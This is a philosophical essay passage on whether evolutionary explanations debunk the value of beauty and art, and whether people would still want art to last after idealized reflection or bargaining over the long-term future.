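Philosophers have mostly made such arguments about morality. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against realism about value in general, the view that some things are good or bad whatever attitudes anyone has toward them. She begins by claiming that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Hardly anyone thinks that kinship is a reason to harm someone, and creatures who did think so would have left few descendants. Realists therefore have to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths about value they believe in.

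Realists may say that selection's influence on our values has no relation to the truth about what is valuable. In that case, Street argues, forming values under that influence is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might get there, but only by luck. Realists can reply that people correct their course by reflecting on their values. Street answers that people can test a value only against other values they hold, and selection influenced those too.

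Or realists may say that selection favored ancestors who could recognize what is truly valuable. But recognizing a truth doesn't always help an animal. An animal that notices a fire can avoid getting burned, while most would gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency electromagnetic waves. Truths about value can't physically harm anyone, so it is unclear why noticing them would have helped our ancestors.

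Street has a simpler explanation. A Venus flytrap snaps shut when an insect lands on it, which feeds the plant. Valuing one's children likewise links a situation to a useful response, because parents who value their children look after them and leave more descendants. They would do so whether or not it is true that children are valuable. Street's explanation also covers values that many people now reject, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group, which our ancestors are very unlikely to have acquired by noticing that it was right.

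### How well the argument fits art

Street's examples concern survival, family and returning favors. Her evidence that selection shaped these values is that they appear in every culture and that chimpanzees seem to have simple versions. The evidence that selection produced people's tastes in art is weaker. Teaching probably contributes a lot to a person's love of twelve-tone music or Gothic arches, and Patel once thought music as a whole was an invention. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, argues that such details matter because the best-known debunking arguments make substantive claims about how people's judgments evolved.

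The second step is harder to reject, because most theories of how art began give beauty itself no role. If people dance because dancing bonded their ancestors, it would have bonded them just as well even if dance had no real beauty. The problem remains if the love of art is a by-product, because selection then didn't shape it to do anything, and it would be a coincidence if it matched an independent standard of beauty.

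According to two theories, people do detect something real when they find a thing beautiful. In Miller's theory, people who admired a carving were judging the carver's skill and health. In Schmidhuber's, people are drawn to patterns they can learn. If beauty is simply skilled work or learnable pattern, selection may have favored people who could recognize it.

Street thinks that replies of this kind only postpone the difficulty. Anyone who gives one must explain why beauty is the same thing as skill rather than, say, size. If the reason is that humans happen to care about skill, beauty depends on human attitudes after all. If beauty would be the same thing as skill no matter what anyone cared about, it is again unclear how evolved creatures could have found that out.

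*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* offers a more hopeful comparison with mathematics. The evolution of the brain and upbringing only partly explain why a competent mathematician believes a theorem, because she also has good reasons for believing it. Ethical beliefs may be similar, if there are ethical truths and people sometimes recognize them. A critic who has studied a string quartet for years may likewise admire it for good reasons, even though her hearing evolved. This doesn't prove that she has recognized any independent beauty, but the origin of her hearing doesn't rule it out.

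### What else the argument would debunk

The philosopher Guy Kahane raises two difficulties for anyone who wants to debunk some values and keep others. The first, from *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, is that such arguments assume that values are objective, since an attitude can miss the truth only if there is a truth to miss. Someone who denies that beauty is objective therefore can't object that evolution failed to lead people to the truth about it.

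Kahane's other objection is that the argument would undermine other values too. The beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad are among the easiest to explain by evolution, since animals that enjoyed injuring themselves would not have survived long. So it is inconsistent to dismiss the love of art as an evolved taste and then say that descendants without art would be fine as long as they were happy. The argument applies equally to ambition and the desire for wealth, which is a problem for anyone who thinks higher output would make up for the loss of art.

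Some philosophers hope to find a value that evolution can't explain. Peter Singer argues that selection favored concern for relatives and for those who return favors, but not the impartial concern for everyone that utilitarians recommend. Kahane replies by imagining a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic tells him that his yard isn't special and he should count every blade of grass in the world. But if counting the grass in one yard is pointless, counting all of it is pointless too. Likewise, if evolution discredits concern for one's family, extending that concern to everyone won't justify it.

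Kahane doubts that selection explains *all* values, because they vary so much between cultures and periods. If selection influenced some values strongly and others weakly, people should lose confidence in each value in proportion to that influence. In the landscape example, suppose people are 1.2 times as likely to be moved by a beautiful landscape as by one that isn't. Being moved should then raise the estimate from 50% to about 55%, rather than to 75%.

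He still expects the damage to be extensive, and thinks it would be hard to predict what survived. He speculates that people might have to replace their present attitudes to pleasure, pain, health and death with "an especially elevated form of perfectionism." If he is right, someone who set out to show that art doesn't matter, and carried the debunking through, might end up with something closer to Parfit's concern for the best things in life than to Sidgwick's concern for happiness.

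### Beauty that causes nothing

The threat is most serious for people who think beauty is fully objective. The philosopher Daan Evers defends a view of this kind in *Aesthetic non-naturalism*, arguing that philosophers of art should take seriously the idea that there are facts about beauty that don't depend on anyone's responses and that no empirical science studies. People argue about beauty and claim to know that things are beautiful. Most philosophers of art also think some judgments of taste are plainly mistaken. Evers quotes Malcolm Budd, who imagines scrambling a few notes together and calling the result *Better Than the Art of Fugue*. Budd thinks it would be absurd to doubt that Bach's *Art of Fugue* is the finer piece.

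Evers also points out that a mathematical proof can be beautiful. A proof is an abstract object with no color, weight or location, so if its beauty is objective, it is hard to see what physical property that beauty could be.

On this view, beauty causes nothing. A vase can catch someone's eye because of its shape and glaze, but its beauty is a further fact that plays no part in this. So it is hard to see how selection could have favored ancestors for noticing beauty. Evers sets aside the question of how anyone could know about such facts, because moral philosophers have already discussed it at length. He allows that the view may ultimately fail over this question, but he aims to show that it deserves as much attention in aesthetics as its counterpart gets in ethics.

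One of Evers's replies to another objection makes the problem worse. The objection is that people disagree about the beauty of even simple things like colors and wallpaper, where inattention or lack of training can hardly be to blame. Evers suggests that some pleasures seem objectively correct to the people who feel them, but that people can feel such pleasures when nothing beautiful is present and fail to feel them when something is. This explains the disagreement, but it also means that a person who finds a wallpaper beautiful can't tell from the feeling alone whether she is right.

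If Evers's view is correct, descendants who cared nothing for beauty could be missing something real, but so could present-day humans. Minds that ignored Beethoven and loved slow changes in a magnetic field might have better taste than people do, and people would have no obvious way to find out.

A defender of objective beauty might answer that some things are more certain than any philosophical argument. In an earlier paper, *Aesthetic properties, mind-independence, and companions in guilt*, Evers (2019) considers an argument that starts from the beauty of Monument Valley. If it is a fact that Monument Valley is beautiful, then there is at least one fact about beauty, and any theory that denies this must be wrong. Kahane discusses a similar argument about the wrongness of setting fire to cats for fun, and notes that the feeling of certainty might itself have an evolutionary explanation.

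Evers thinks such an explanation is harder to find for beauty. Early humans may have benefited from regarding moral rules as having special authority, because people who did so would cooperate more reliably. But an animal could enjoy a view without thinking that everyone else ought to enjoy it. Evers suggests that seeing healthy things as objectively good might have been useful, or that a group might have held together better if its members thought their rituals were objectively beautiful. He calls these ideas highly speculative.

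There may be less to explain than this suggests. In *Aesthetic non-naturalism*, Evers reports that the vast majority of ordinary people in empirical studies deny that judgments of beauty are objective. In the 2019 paper, he doubts that beauty is independent of people's minds. It would be odd to know a painting well, dislike everything about it and still think it beautiful.

He is more hopeful about artistic merit. The philosopher Noël Carroll stays up all night reading Stephen King, whom he considers a bad writer, and admires some art that he dislikes. If people can judge a novel's merit without relying on how much they enjoyed it, an evolutionary explanation of their enjoyment won't by itself discredit the judgment. We would still need to know where the standards behind the judgment came from.

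### The argument from flowers

Street's dilemma would be much weaker if evolution sometimes favored real beauty. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch gives a reason to think it does. He discussed the subject again in a *Nature* interview, Deutsch and Sainani's *Q&A* (2015).

Deutsch accepts that people learn some of their tastes and that these are subjective, but he thinks flowers show that not all beauty is subjective. Within one species, a signal and the taste for it can evolve together in almost any direction, so a toad's croak needs to please only toads. A flower has to attract insects, which are too distantly related to it to share signals and tastes of this kind. Deutsch infers that flowers had to meet a standard that isn't peculiar to one species. People played no part in the evolution of wild flowers, yet they find flowers beautiful, and he thinks the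 best explanation is that flowers *are* beautiful.

If Deutsch is right, selection favored beauty because it can attract creatures that share no private code. In the distant future, minds of very different designs that needed to attract one another might also arrive at the same standard of beauty, and their art might be less alien to us than a magnetic symphony.

But insects and people aren't always attracted to the same things. Some flowers attract flies by smelling of rotting meat, which few people enjoy. Some orchids attract male bees by imitating the look and scent of females, which depends on the kind of private code that flowers supposedly lack.

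Where insects and people do agree, a simpler explanation is that the contrast and repetition Mendoza Straffon finds in effective signals probably help both to notice and remember those signals. Flowers that rely on insects need them to return to others of the same kind, so they benefit from being memorable. People rarely admire the flowers of grasses, which are pollinated by wind and don't need to attract pollinators. Deutsch would predict this, but we would also expect it if people simply notice whatever is conspicuous.

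Even a standard shared by bees, humans and future machines might not be objective in Street's sense. It could be whatever pleases minds that have to recognize patterns. Beauty would then still depend on the responses of a group, though a very large one.

### If beauty depends on responses

David Hume compared beauty to color. An object is red if it looks red to people with healthy eyes in daylight, and a work is beautiful if it pleases good judges. A good judge notices fine differences, has experience of similar works, sets aside prejudice and has a sound understanding. On this view, a person who dismisses a symphony out of jealousy of the composer is making a mistake, but a good judge who loves it is not, however human hearing evolved. Similarly, people who learn that color vision may have helped primates find fruit don't start to doubt that tomatoes are red.

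Evers thinks that this account gives other people's reactions too much importance. People don't usually stop finding something beautiful when they hear that experts disagree. Some critics praised the film *Boyhood* and others thought it a failure, and neither side changed its mind on learning that the other disagreed. A critic who has second thoughts looks at the film again for something she missed, rather than just counting how many critics disagree with her. Judgments of beauty might instead express feelings and be neither true nor false, or they might be true by the speaker's own standards. On either view, there is no independent truth about beauty that evolution could have led us to miss, so both views escape the debunking argument as easily as Hume's account does.

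Street gives a similar answer for value in general. In her view, nothing was valuable before life began. Then creatures began to value things, and those that valued certain things tended to survive. What is valuable for a person depends on the attitudes she starts with and on how well each holds up when examined in light of the others. People can still be mistaken about what is valuable, as when someone's contempt for outsiders conflicts with his deeper values. But an attitude isn't a mistake just because it evolved.

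If beauty depends on our responses, descendants who felt nothing for it would be making no mistake either. Street says that if humans had evolved to be more like lions, whose females soon accept a male that has killed their cubs, their considered values would also have been very different. On this view, descendants who had lost every aesthetic response through competition could examine their values as carefully as anyone and find nothing missing.

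Defining "beautiful" as whatever pleases humans as they are now would not avoid this result. A sunset would stay beautiful even if nobody in the future enjoyed it, but the descendants could define their own word by *their* responses and apply it to a well-organized warehouse. As Street points out about the word "good," the two groups would be talking past each other, and no standard outside both would show that one of them was right.

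People today can still have reason to regret such a future. On Street's view, people's reasons come from their own attitudes, which can include attitudes toward what happens after they die. A woman who wants her grandchildren to love one another would have reason to regret their hating one another, even if they had been made not to mind it.

In *Is Beauty Subjective*, the philosopher James Shelley thinks that the usual choice between objective and subjective beauty is too simple. He argues that people who disagree about beauty must have something to disagree about, so it is probably objective in some moderate sense and subjective in another. The more beauty depends on human responses, the less likely people are to have been wrong about it all along, but the harder it is for them to say that minds with different responses would be wrong.

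### Is art really about showing off?

A different kind of debunking questions people's motives rather than beauty itself. In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Robin Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler argue that many activities have a hidden purpose, and that much of art's purpose is to show off. According to Nintil's review of the book, *it is about signaling! :)*, Hanson has argued for years that "X is not about X." In a 2018 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception*, he says conversation seems to be about exchanging information but is more plausibly about showing off.

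Here "about" may mean that selection favored art because it showed off the artist's abilities, or that artists today are *trying* to show off. The first can be true without the second, just as people can want sex without wanting children. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* similarly warns against explaining what people now think, feel and do directly by the origins of a capacity.

Simler and Hanson do make a claim about present motives. In a passage quoted in a review of *The Elephant in the Brain*, they write that brains act in their owners' interest while trying not to look selfish, and often keep the conscious mind "in the dark" to make the pretense easier. A pianist may honestly say that she plays for love of the music and still be playing to impress. Her sincerity is therefore not evidence for or against their claim, so they need some other way to tell what motivates her.

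The main evidence about art in *The Elephant in the Brain* is that its value to people depends heavily on facts that can't be seen or heard in the work. A summary of the book gives originality as an example. Prospect's *Art imitates life* similarly points out that a copy of a slice of cheesecake tastes as good as the first, but people value a reproduction of a Rembrandt less than the original.

This counts against the idea that people care only about how art looks or sounds. It fits the theory that viewers are judging the artist, but other explanations fit it too. Korsgaard's woman with her grandmother's clumsy watercolor would not accept a perfect copy, though the picture doesn't show that her grandmother had any impressive ability. People also like to own things that particular people have touched. And even if viewers do judge artists' abilities, that doesn't explain why the artist made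 the work.

A better test is what people do when they can no longer show off. Someone who plays only to impress, even unconsciously, should lose interest once she has no prospect of an audience, but a love of playing that evolved because it impressed people can persist without one. If a choir of 40 gives up public concerts for good and 36 members keep coming, impressing the public was essential for at most four of them. The others may still be trying to impress one another, so it would help to know how many also sing at home when nobody can hear. If art is *largely* showing off, as Simler and Hanson claim, most would stop singing once they had no one to impress.

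The answer would affect what descendants stood to lose. Singers who only wanted to impress people would be satisfied with a more efficient way to do it, but that wouldn't replace singing for those who love it.

Mixed motives are probably common. Simler himself combines Miller's ideas with those of Deutsch and Prum in Melting Asphalt's *A Natural History of Beauty*. Showing off also doesn't rule out beauty, since a guest who tells a story to seem clever may still tell a very good story.

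### Love that outlasts its explanation

People already debunk one another's tastes in everyday life. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives examples such as "You just like opera because you want to be all classy." In *Debunking Taste*, he asks what someone is supposed to do if their love is sincere and the explanation is true.

Nguyen finds that moral debunking is easier to act on than debunking of taste. A man who grew up believing that women should obey men, and who learns that the belief came from an oppressive society, can treat women as equals even if his old feelings linger. Taste is different because what people listen to, eat and hang on their walls should mostly match what they enjoy. A friend of Nguyen's accepted that growing up in an all-white community with racist parents had taught her to dislike rap, but it still sounded ugly and hostile to her, and she kept listening to gentle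 singer-songwriters. Nguyen calls it phenomenal resistance when a felt response persists though the person no longer endorses it.

Learning where a love came from does sometimes weaken or end it. Nguyen stopped finding diamonds beautiful enough to spend money on when he learned how the diamond industry's advertising had linked them to romance and status. He also once enjoyed an action movie until somebody pointed out that it exploited fantasies of power, and then it seemed tawdry. But he notes that this usually happens because the criticism made him look at the work again and see something he had missed.

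Nguyen thinks debunking usually works better against the limits of a person's taste than against its content. As a student, he realized that nearly all his books and records were by white authors and musicians. His education and his parents' upbringing in colonial and postcolonial Vietnam easily explained this. He couldn't stop loving Beethoven and Dostoevsky, but he now had a reason to spend time on music he had dismissed, and he came to love rap.

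Nguyen argues that subtle art takes time to appreciate, and people who think a kind of music is worthless won't give it that time, so they never hear anything to change their minds. It is therefore easier to miss something good than to be deeply moved by something with nothing good in it. Nguyen says he can hardly conceive of Beethoven's music turning out not to be beautiful, but can easily imagine that he has overlooked other wonders.

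He adds that people can usually answer a social debunking of their taste with one of their own. For example, a populist says that experts praise difficult art to keep the lower classes out, and an expert replies that companies train the public to like whatever is easy to manufacture. Both sides end up with more to enjoy if they use these explanations to ask what the other is ignoring, rather than to destroy each other's taste, which would leave no beauty for anyone.

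### From social origins to evolved ones

Nguyen's examples concern class, race and advertising, and only part of what he says about them applies to evolution. The resistance he describes surely does. Few people who read Miller's theory will enjoy Beethoven less afterward. An evolutionary explanation may even be easier to live with than a social one, because it applies to everyone and doesn't imply that anyone is snobbish or racist.

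An argument against every taste at once is also much broader than one against diamonds. Nguyen knew how to live without diamonds, but someone who gave up every taste would have no way to choose curtains or dinner. This difficulty shows only that the argument is hard to live by. Someone could go on loving Beethoven for life and still have no independent reason to think that the love was correct.

The case for wider taste applies less fully to descendants' art. Humans evolved to hear only some frequencies and to learn some patterns more easily than others, and nothing suggests that beauty stops at those limits. That is a good reason not to dismiss a descendant's magnetic symphony as noise. But Nguyen could learn to love rap by listening to it and talking to people who already loved it. Humans couldn't sense the symphony, and nobody can yet ask its composer what to pay attention to.

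Nguyen's advice also depends on already loving something. A person who loves opera can come to love rap as well, but minds that had never been moved by anything would have no love to build on. They might explain human art to one another as an odd habit of primates, and no feeling of their own would make them doubt that this explanation was complete.

Uploads who did love music could act on a debunking argument more easily than people can. Nguyen observes that tastes are hard to change quickly, so a person who loses an argument about opera usually keeps listening to it. An upload could have an engineer remove the taste the same day. Nguyen suspects that few debunkers want anyone to give up beauty altogether, perhaps to get more work done. Uploads competing for hardware might want to give it up for that reason, and they could cite a debunking argument as a respectable reason for doing what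 competition already rewarded.

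## Would people still want art to last after careful reflection?

An upload that had an engineer remove its love of music would probably be pleased, since it would have more time for work and wouldn't miss music. But its satisfaction would be poor evidence that it had chosen well, because the edit would also have removed whatever might have made it regret the choice. Descendants who lost art through selection would be in the same position, since selection would have left them with tastes suited to life without art.

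People's present tastes may rest on ignorance. Someone might want art to last only because she has never considered what people would have to give up for it, or because she imagines a world without art as a boring version of her own. Some philosophers therefore judge choices by idealized values, the values a person would hold if she were fully informed and had time to reflect well.

### Advisers who know more

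The philosopher Peter Railton developed a well-known version of this idea in the 1980s. He argued that what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she knew everything relevant about herself and her situation and could imagine it vividly. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he were better informed, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

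Railton asks what the adviser would want *for the actual person* because the two may have different needs. A woman who knew every string quartet by heart might not want to go to a concert, but she could still want her less knowledgeable self to go.

In 1989, David Lewis argued that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing something, he meant wanting to want it, so an addict who wishes she didn't crave a drug doesn't value the drug. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible, so a person judging a life full of music would have to imagine living it in detail. Lewis took "we" to mean the speaker and others like her, and he didn't claim that every kind of mind would value the same things.

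In 2004, Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole by proposing a goal for a future superintelligent AI, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where people's wishes coincided. If nearly everyone would want a future with music under those conditions, and hardly anyone would want to rule it out, the AI would help music last.

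The answer may depend on who does the reflecting. On Street's view, descendants with no feeling for beauty could reflect carefully and find nothing missing, so their reflection might just confirm what selection had done. Reflection is more informative for people alive now, who have that feeling and may be wrong about what it is worth.

### Can anyone trust an idealized self?

Joe Carlsmith, who imagined the locust, was drawn to theories of this kind but raised several objections to them in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values. No human brain could hold full information, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This larger self would most like a world full of complex patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. It can't explain the appeal to him, though it says the patterns are a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create that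 world or one full of happy puppies, whose appeal he already sees. He would prefer the mirrors if he went through the changes that produced the larger brain, but enough changes to a brain could make a person prefer almost anything.

Carlsmith therefore needs a way to tell insight from brainwashing. He imagines a novel that contains no false statements but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. An altruist would regard the book's effect as brainwashing before she read it and as insight afterward. We couldn't check which view was right, as we could in a dispute about the date of a battle, because on the theories he is discussing, nothing is valuable apart from what the idealized person would value.

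People could choose for themselves how to reflect, but they may be torn about that too, and some would choose a method that protected their prejudices. Leaving the choice to the idealized self is circular, because the method shapes the self that judges it. A man brainwashed into loving paper clips might well approve of the brainwashing. There is also no obvious point at which to stop reflecting. If ten copies of a person should think for a thousand years, it is hard to say why a hundred copies shouldn't think for a billion.

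Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves can advise a person, but she still has to decide which of them to trust. He thinks they can be useful even when they disagree. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to devote everything to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those versions disagreed about much else. A person wondering about art can likewise ask whether most of the versions of herself that she has reason to trust would want to keep it.

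### One person thinks it through

Ruth, an imaginary accountant who plays the cello in an amateur quartet, wants to know whether she would still want music to last if she thought about it carefully. She reads about the origins of music and accepts that she might not love the cello if music had never helped her ancestors impress or befriend one another, but she loves it as much as before. The reading also makes her notice that she practices hardest when her colleagues are coming to listen. She doesn't like being motivated by a wish to impress them, so she stops giving recitals but continues to play in the quartet.

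Next, Ruth imagines life without music. At first she pictures herself on a Thursday evening with nothing to play. This upsets her, but it is misleading, because descendants who had never cared for music wouldn't miss it. She then imagines a woman with musical anhedonia, who gets no pleasure from music but enjoys her work and has close friends. Ruth is no longer upset, but she still thinks this woman is missing something. On Lewis's theory, this second reaction counts for more than the first because Ruth still has it after imagining such a life more accurately, though a critic could say that she is only expressing her own taste.

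She then considers how much her descendants should give up for music. She already spends about 5% of her waking hours on the cello, so she would gladly have them spend 1% of their resources on music if they had no rivals. If spending that 1% would eventually cause them to die out, she would rather they put music off until the competition was over. And if those resources could prevent a famine, she would want them to do that first.

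Ruth could reach any of several conclusions:

- **Keep music for its own sake.** She would want it to last even if a pill could make her descendants just as happy.
- **Keep it for their welfare.** She would accept the pill if it really did everything for them that music does.
- **Widen her taste.** As Nguyen did with rap, she might suspect that she is missing other kinds of beauty, and hope that her descendants find them.
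- **Let it go.** She might realize that what she loved was the company of the other three players, and be content if her descendants had friends but no quartets.

The order of the steps could affect which of these she reaches. If she first spent a year among people absorbed in their work and came to share their enthusiasm, the quartet might seem like a mere hobby. If she had just heard a wonderful concert, their lives might seem bleak. Carlsmith suspects that the order could matter even for someone who eventually had all the same experiences. If Ruth were an upload, she could send out 1,000 copies of herself to take the steps in different orders. If 900 came back wanting music to last, the conclusion would be fairly robust for her, but it would be little evidence of what someone who started with different tastes would conclude.

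### Darwin's lost taste for poetry

Charles Darwin lost much of his love of art and thought about what the loss meant. In *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin*, he recalls that until he was thirty or older he took great pleasure in poets such as Milton, Wordsworth and Shelley, and that music gave him "very great delight." He wrote this account for his family between 1876 and 1881, when he was around 70, according to The New York Sun's *The Bump of Reverence*. By then he couldn't bear to read a line of poetry, and when he tried Shakespeare again he found it so dull that it nauseated him. Music mostly set him thinking about his work.

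He still took some pleasure in fine scenery, and he loved having novels read aloud to him, as long as they didn't end unhappily. Histories and travel books interested him as much as ever. But he felt that his mind had turned into a machine for "grinding general laws" out of masses of facts, and he couldn't understand why this should have destroyed his taste for poetry and music in particular.

Darwin called the change "a loss of happiness" and thought it might also have harmed his intellect and, more probably, his moral character. If he could live his life again, he would make a rule of reading some poetry and listening to some music at least once a week. This is much like the advice Railton has in mind. The older Darwin knew how little of his love of Shelley would be left after decades of research, which he couldn't have known when he was young.

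His stated reasons mostly concern what poetry and music did for him, so they support keeping art for the sake of people's welfare. They would be weaker reasons for descendants whose happiness and character didn't depend on art. He also regretted losing a pleasure he remembered, so a descendant who had never enjoyed a poem could understand the passage without feeling any loss.

Darwin is one man, and he was old and had been ill for years, so it is hard to know how much his work was to blame. There is also little sign that the loss held him back as a scientist. He reports that his love of natural science stayed strong, and he published a substantial book on the movement of plants in 1880. If other minds are like his, a competitor might lose its taste for poetry without getting worse at its job, and still have reason to regret the loss.

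### Judges who know both pleasures

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both clearly prefer it. He expected these people to prefer pleasures that use the mind's higher faculties, and to refuse to give them up for any amount of a lower pleasure, much as Parfit's perfectionist would refuse any amount of muzak. He held that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is only because he knows just one of the two lives.

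Descendants who lacked aesthetic capacity couldn't judge between the pleasure of art and their own pleasures, because they would never have felt the pleasure of art. They could sit through *King Lear* and describe the plot, but they wouldn't enjoy it as art. Even if they were content, their contentment would not be evidence against the value of art.

Present-day humans aren't qualified to judge either. Nobody alive has felt whatever joy one of Bostrom's eager uploads might take in improving the eighth decimal place of an economic measure. Ruth can compare the cello only with accountancy as she experiences it, not as a mind designed to love it would.

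An upload might be able to know both pleasures. Suppose that 1,000 contented workers each borrow a human capacity for music for a year while keeping their joy in work, and that 950 of them then choose to keep the music. Mill would count this as strong evidence in favor of music. But Carlsmith describes machines that produce bliss so intense that regular users come to regard time inside them as the highest good. An engineer who could adjust the strength of both pleasures could likewise determine the workers' choice in advance. It isn't clear what strengths would be fair when the capacities are borrowed.

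Mill also had to explain why people who have enjoyed poetry sometimes abandon it. He compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant, and thought it died if a person's work and company gave them no chance to use it. On this view, such people abandon poetry because they can no longer enjoy it, not because they have judged it to be lacking. Darwin suspected something similar about himself, and thought parts of his brain might not have wasted away if he had used them regularly.

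This explanation could make it impossible for poetry to fail the test. If everyone who gives up poetry must have lost the capacity for it, no qualified judge can prefer something else. A fairer test would ask people to choose while poems still moved them. Darwin would have qualified at thirty, but by seventy he would have had to judge partly from memory. He still wished then that he had kept reading poetry.

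### What people say about beauty

Hume and Kant both thought that when we call something beautiful, we claim more than that we like it. Cova, in *Experimental philosophy of aesthetics*, reviews surveys suggesting that most people disagree. Cova et al. asked over 2,000 people in 19 countries to name something very beautiful and imagine meeting someone who said it wasn't beautiful at all. In every region, the least popular answer was that only one of them was correct, chosen by between 4.8% and 22% of participants. East Asian participants tended to say that both were correct, and South Americans that neither was. In an earlier study, most people said it was a matter of opinion whether Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown.

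The philosopher Nick Zangwill objected that people might say neither side is right because neither has good reasons, even if there is a correct answer. Cova tested this by adding an answer option for that case. When the disagreement was about whether Caesar ate soup on his 21st birthday, 45.8% of participants chose it. When it was about whether the *Mona Lisa* is beautiful, only 2.8% did, and 2.8% said one side was right. About 41% said both were right because it depends on the person or the situation, and about 40% said there was no fact of the matter.

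However, people still think some judgments of taste are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024) describes a study in which most participants agreed that good and bad taste exist. In another, participants were less likely to accept that the Eiffel Tower is beautiful as a true judgment if the speaker was high on drugs. Contesi and colleagues argue that people who call beauty subjective when a researcher asks may still treat it as objective when they argue about art. Evers notes that people with a serious interest in the arts are more likely to believe in objective standards, and suggests that they may be better at telling such standards from personal preference.

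These surveys didn't cover whether art should last. But they suggest that many people could learn where their taste came from without much shock, since they never thought it reflected an independent truth and evidently love beautiful things anyway.

A 2021 study by Joerg Fingerhut and colleagues, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is more relevant to descendants. It found that people think someone whose aesthetic taste changes is no longer the same person. If so, they might see minds without aesthetic taste more as humanity's replacements than as its heirs. They might also distrust an idealized adviser who no longer liked anything they liked.

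Nobody seems to have tested whether an evolutionary explanation of art makes people enjoy art less or care less about its survival. The nearest evidence comes from three experiments on scientific and religious beliefs in *Explanations Versus Applications* (Preston and Epley, 2005). Participants valued a belief more after using it to explain other things, and less after coming up with explanations for the belief itself. Explaining a love of music might also make people value it less, but it is much easier to doubt a belief than to stop enjoying a song.

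In a simple, direct test, researchers could give some concertgoers a short account of Miller's theory and others an account of how violins are made, then ask how much they enjoyed the concert and how much they would donate to keep the orchestra going. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

### Would reflective people agree?

Even if Ruth reached a stable conclusion, other people might reach different ones. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about what people would choose for the long-term future, doubts that reflection would lead them to agree. People with very different values agree today that health and wealth matter, largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone had plenty of both, people would turn to what they wanted for its own sake, and they might want very different things.

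Some parents pay for music lessons because they want their children to love music, while others hope that practice will teach discipline. If an engineer could supply discipline directly, only the first group would still have a reason to pay.

The essay compares reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after ten meters, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. If there are objective truths about value, reflection might lead people to the same beliefs, but they wouldn't necessarily want to act on them. If there aren't, Forethought sees little reason to expect full agreement. Two people could both decide that only happiness matters and still disagree about which experiences are the happiest. Two perfectionists could agree that the best art is irreplaceable, but one might mean Mozart and the other slow changes in a magnetic field.

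People may also refuse to follow the advice they would give themselves after ideal reflection. Someone buying a birthday present for her partner might suspect that, after countless years of reflection, she would think the money should go elsewhere, but she would probably still buy the present. Forethought thinks most people today would find the idea of such reflection confusing, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see the person they would become as an unwelcome stranger.

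But Forethought is asking whether people would agree on how to bring about a nearly ideal future, which is far harder than agreeing that art should survive somewhere. Ruth would give up on art only if she reached the last of the conclusions open to her, and even then she would have no reason to oppose it unless it used resources she wanted for something else. With any of the others, she would want to keep some art, though which art and why would depend on the conclusion. It would be surprising if most people who start out loving art ended up wanting none of it.

 

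### What a compromise would set aside

People who disagree about the future could still trade. Forethought gives the example of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He could acquire most of them while owning a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because their owners would rather have his money.

Lovers of natural beauty could do the same with landscapes. Suppose there are a million planets, 1,000 of them beautiful, and beauty lovers own 1,000 planets chosen at random while miners own the rest. On average, the beauty lovers would own only one beautiful planet. If the miners care only about metal and every planet has the same amount, the beauty lovers can swap their 999 dull planets for the other 999 beautiful ones. They would then own all the beautiful planets, and the miners would have as much metal as before.

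Two groups can also share the same resources. Suppose one group wants happy minds, the other wants great music, and each owns half of a planet. If they keep their halves separate, each gets half of what it could get from the whole planet. If filling the planet with happy musicians would give each group 90% instead, both should prefer to share.

Forethought doesn't estimate how much a compromise would set aside for art. The amount would depend largely on whether art lovers could ever have enough. If one galaxy of musicians, painters and audiences would satisfy them, and a billion galaxies were available, everyone else would give up only a billionth of the total. But if they thought that twice as much art was always twice as good, they would always want more. Forethought also mentions people who might each want to have more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. Two such rivals could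 use up any amount of space.

Anyone who cares about the *enjoyment* of art would want a reserve to include minds that could still be moved by art, as well as paintings and recordings. Those minds would need enough security that they didn't have to compete for a living.

Such a bargain could fail in several ways. If only a few people held power, there might be no art lovers among them. A majority could ban an activity it considered pointless. Someone who cared nothing for paintings could threaten to burn them unless art lovers paid, and Forethought warns that such threats could destroy much of the value gained through trade. Competition might also determine the future before anyone could choose it.

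Timing also matters, because if selection had already removed art lovers, the remaining minds could bargain fairly and still set nothing aside for art. An earlier agreement would help only if it bound later generations that no longer saw the point of it. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts nobody could break, which might let people who love art now protect it from descendants who don't.
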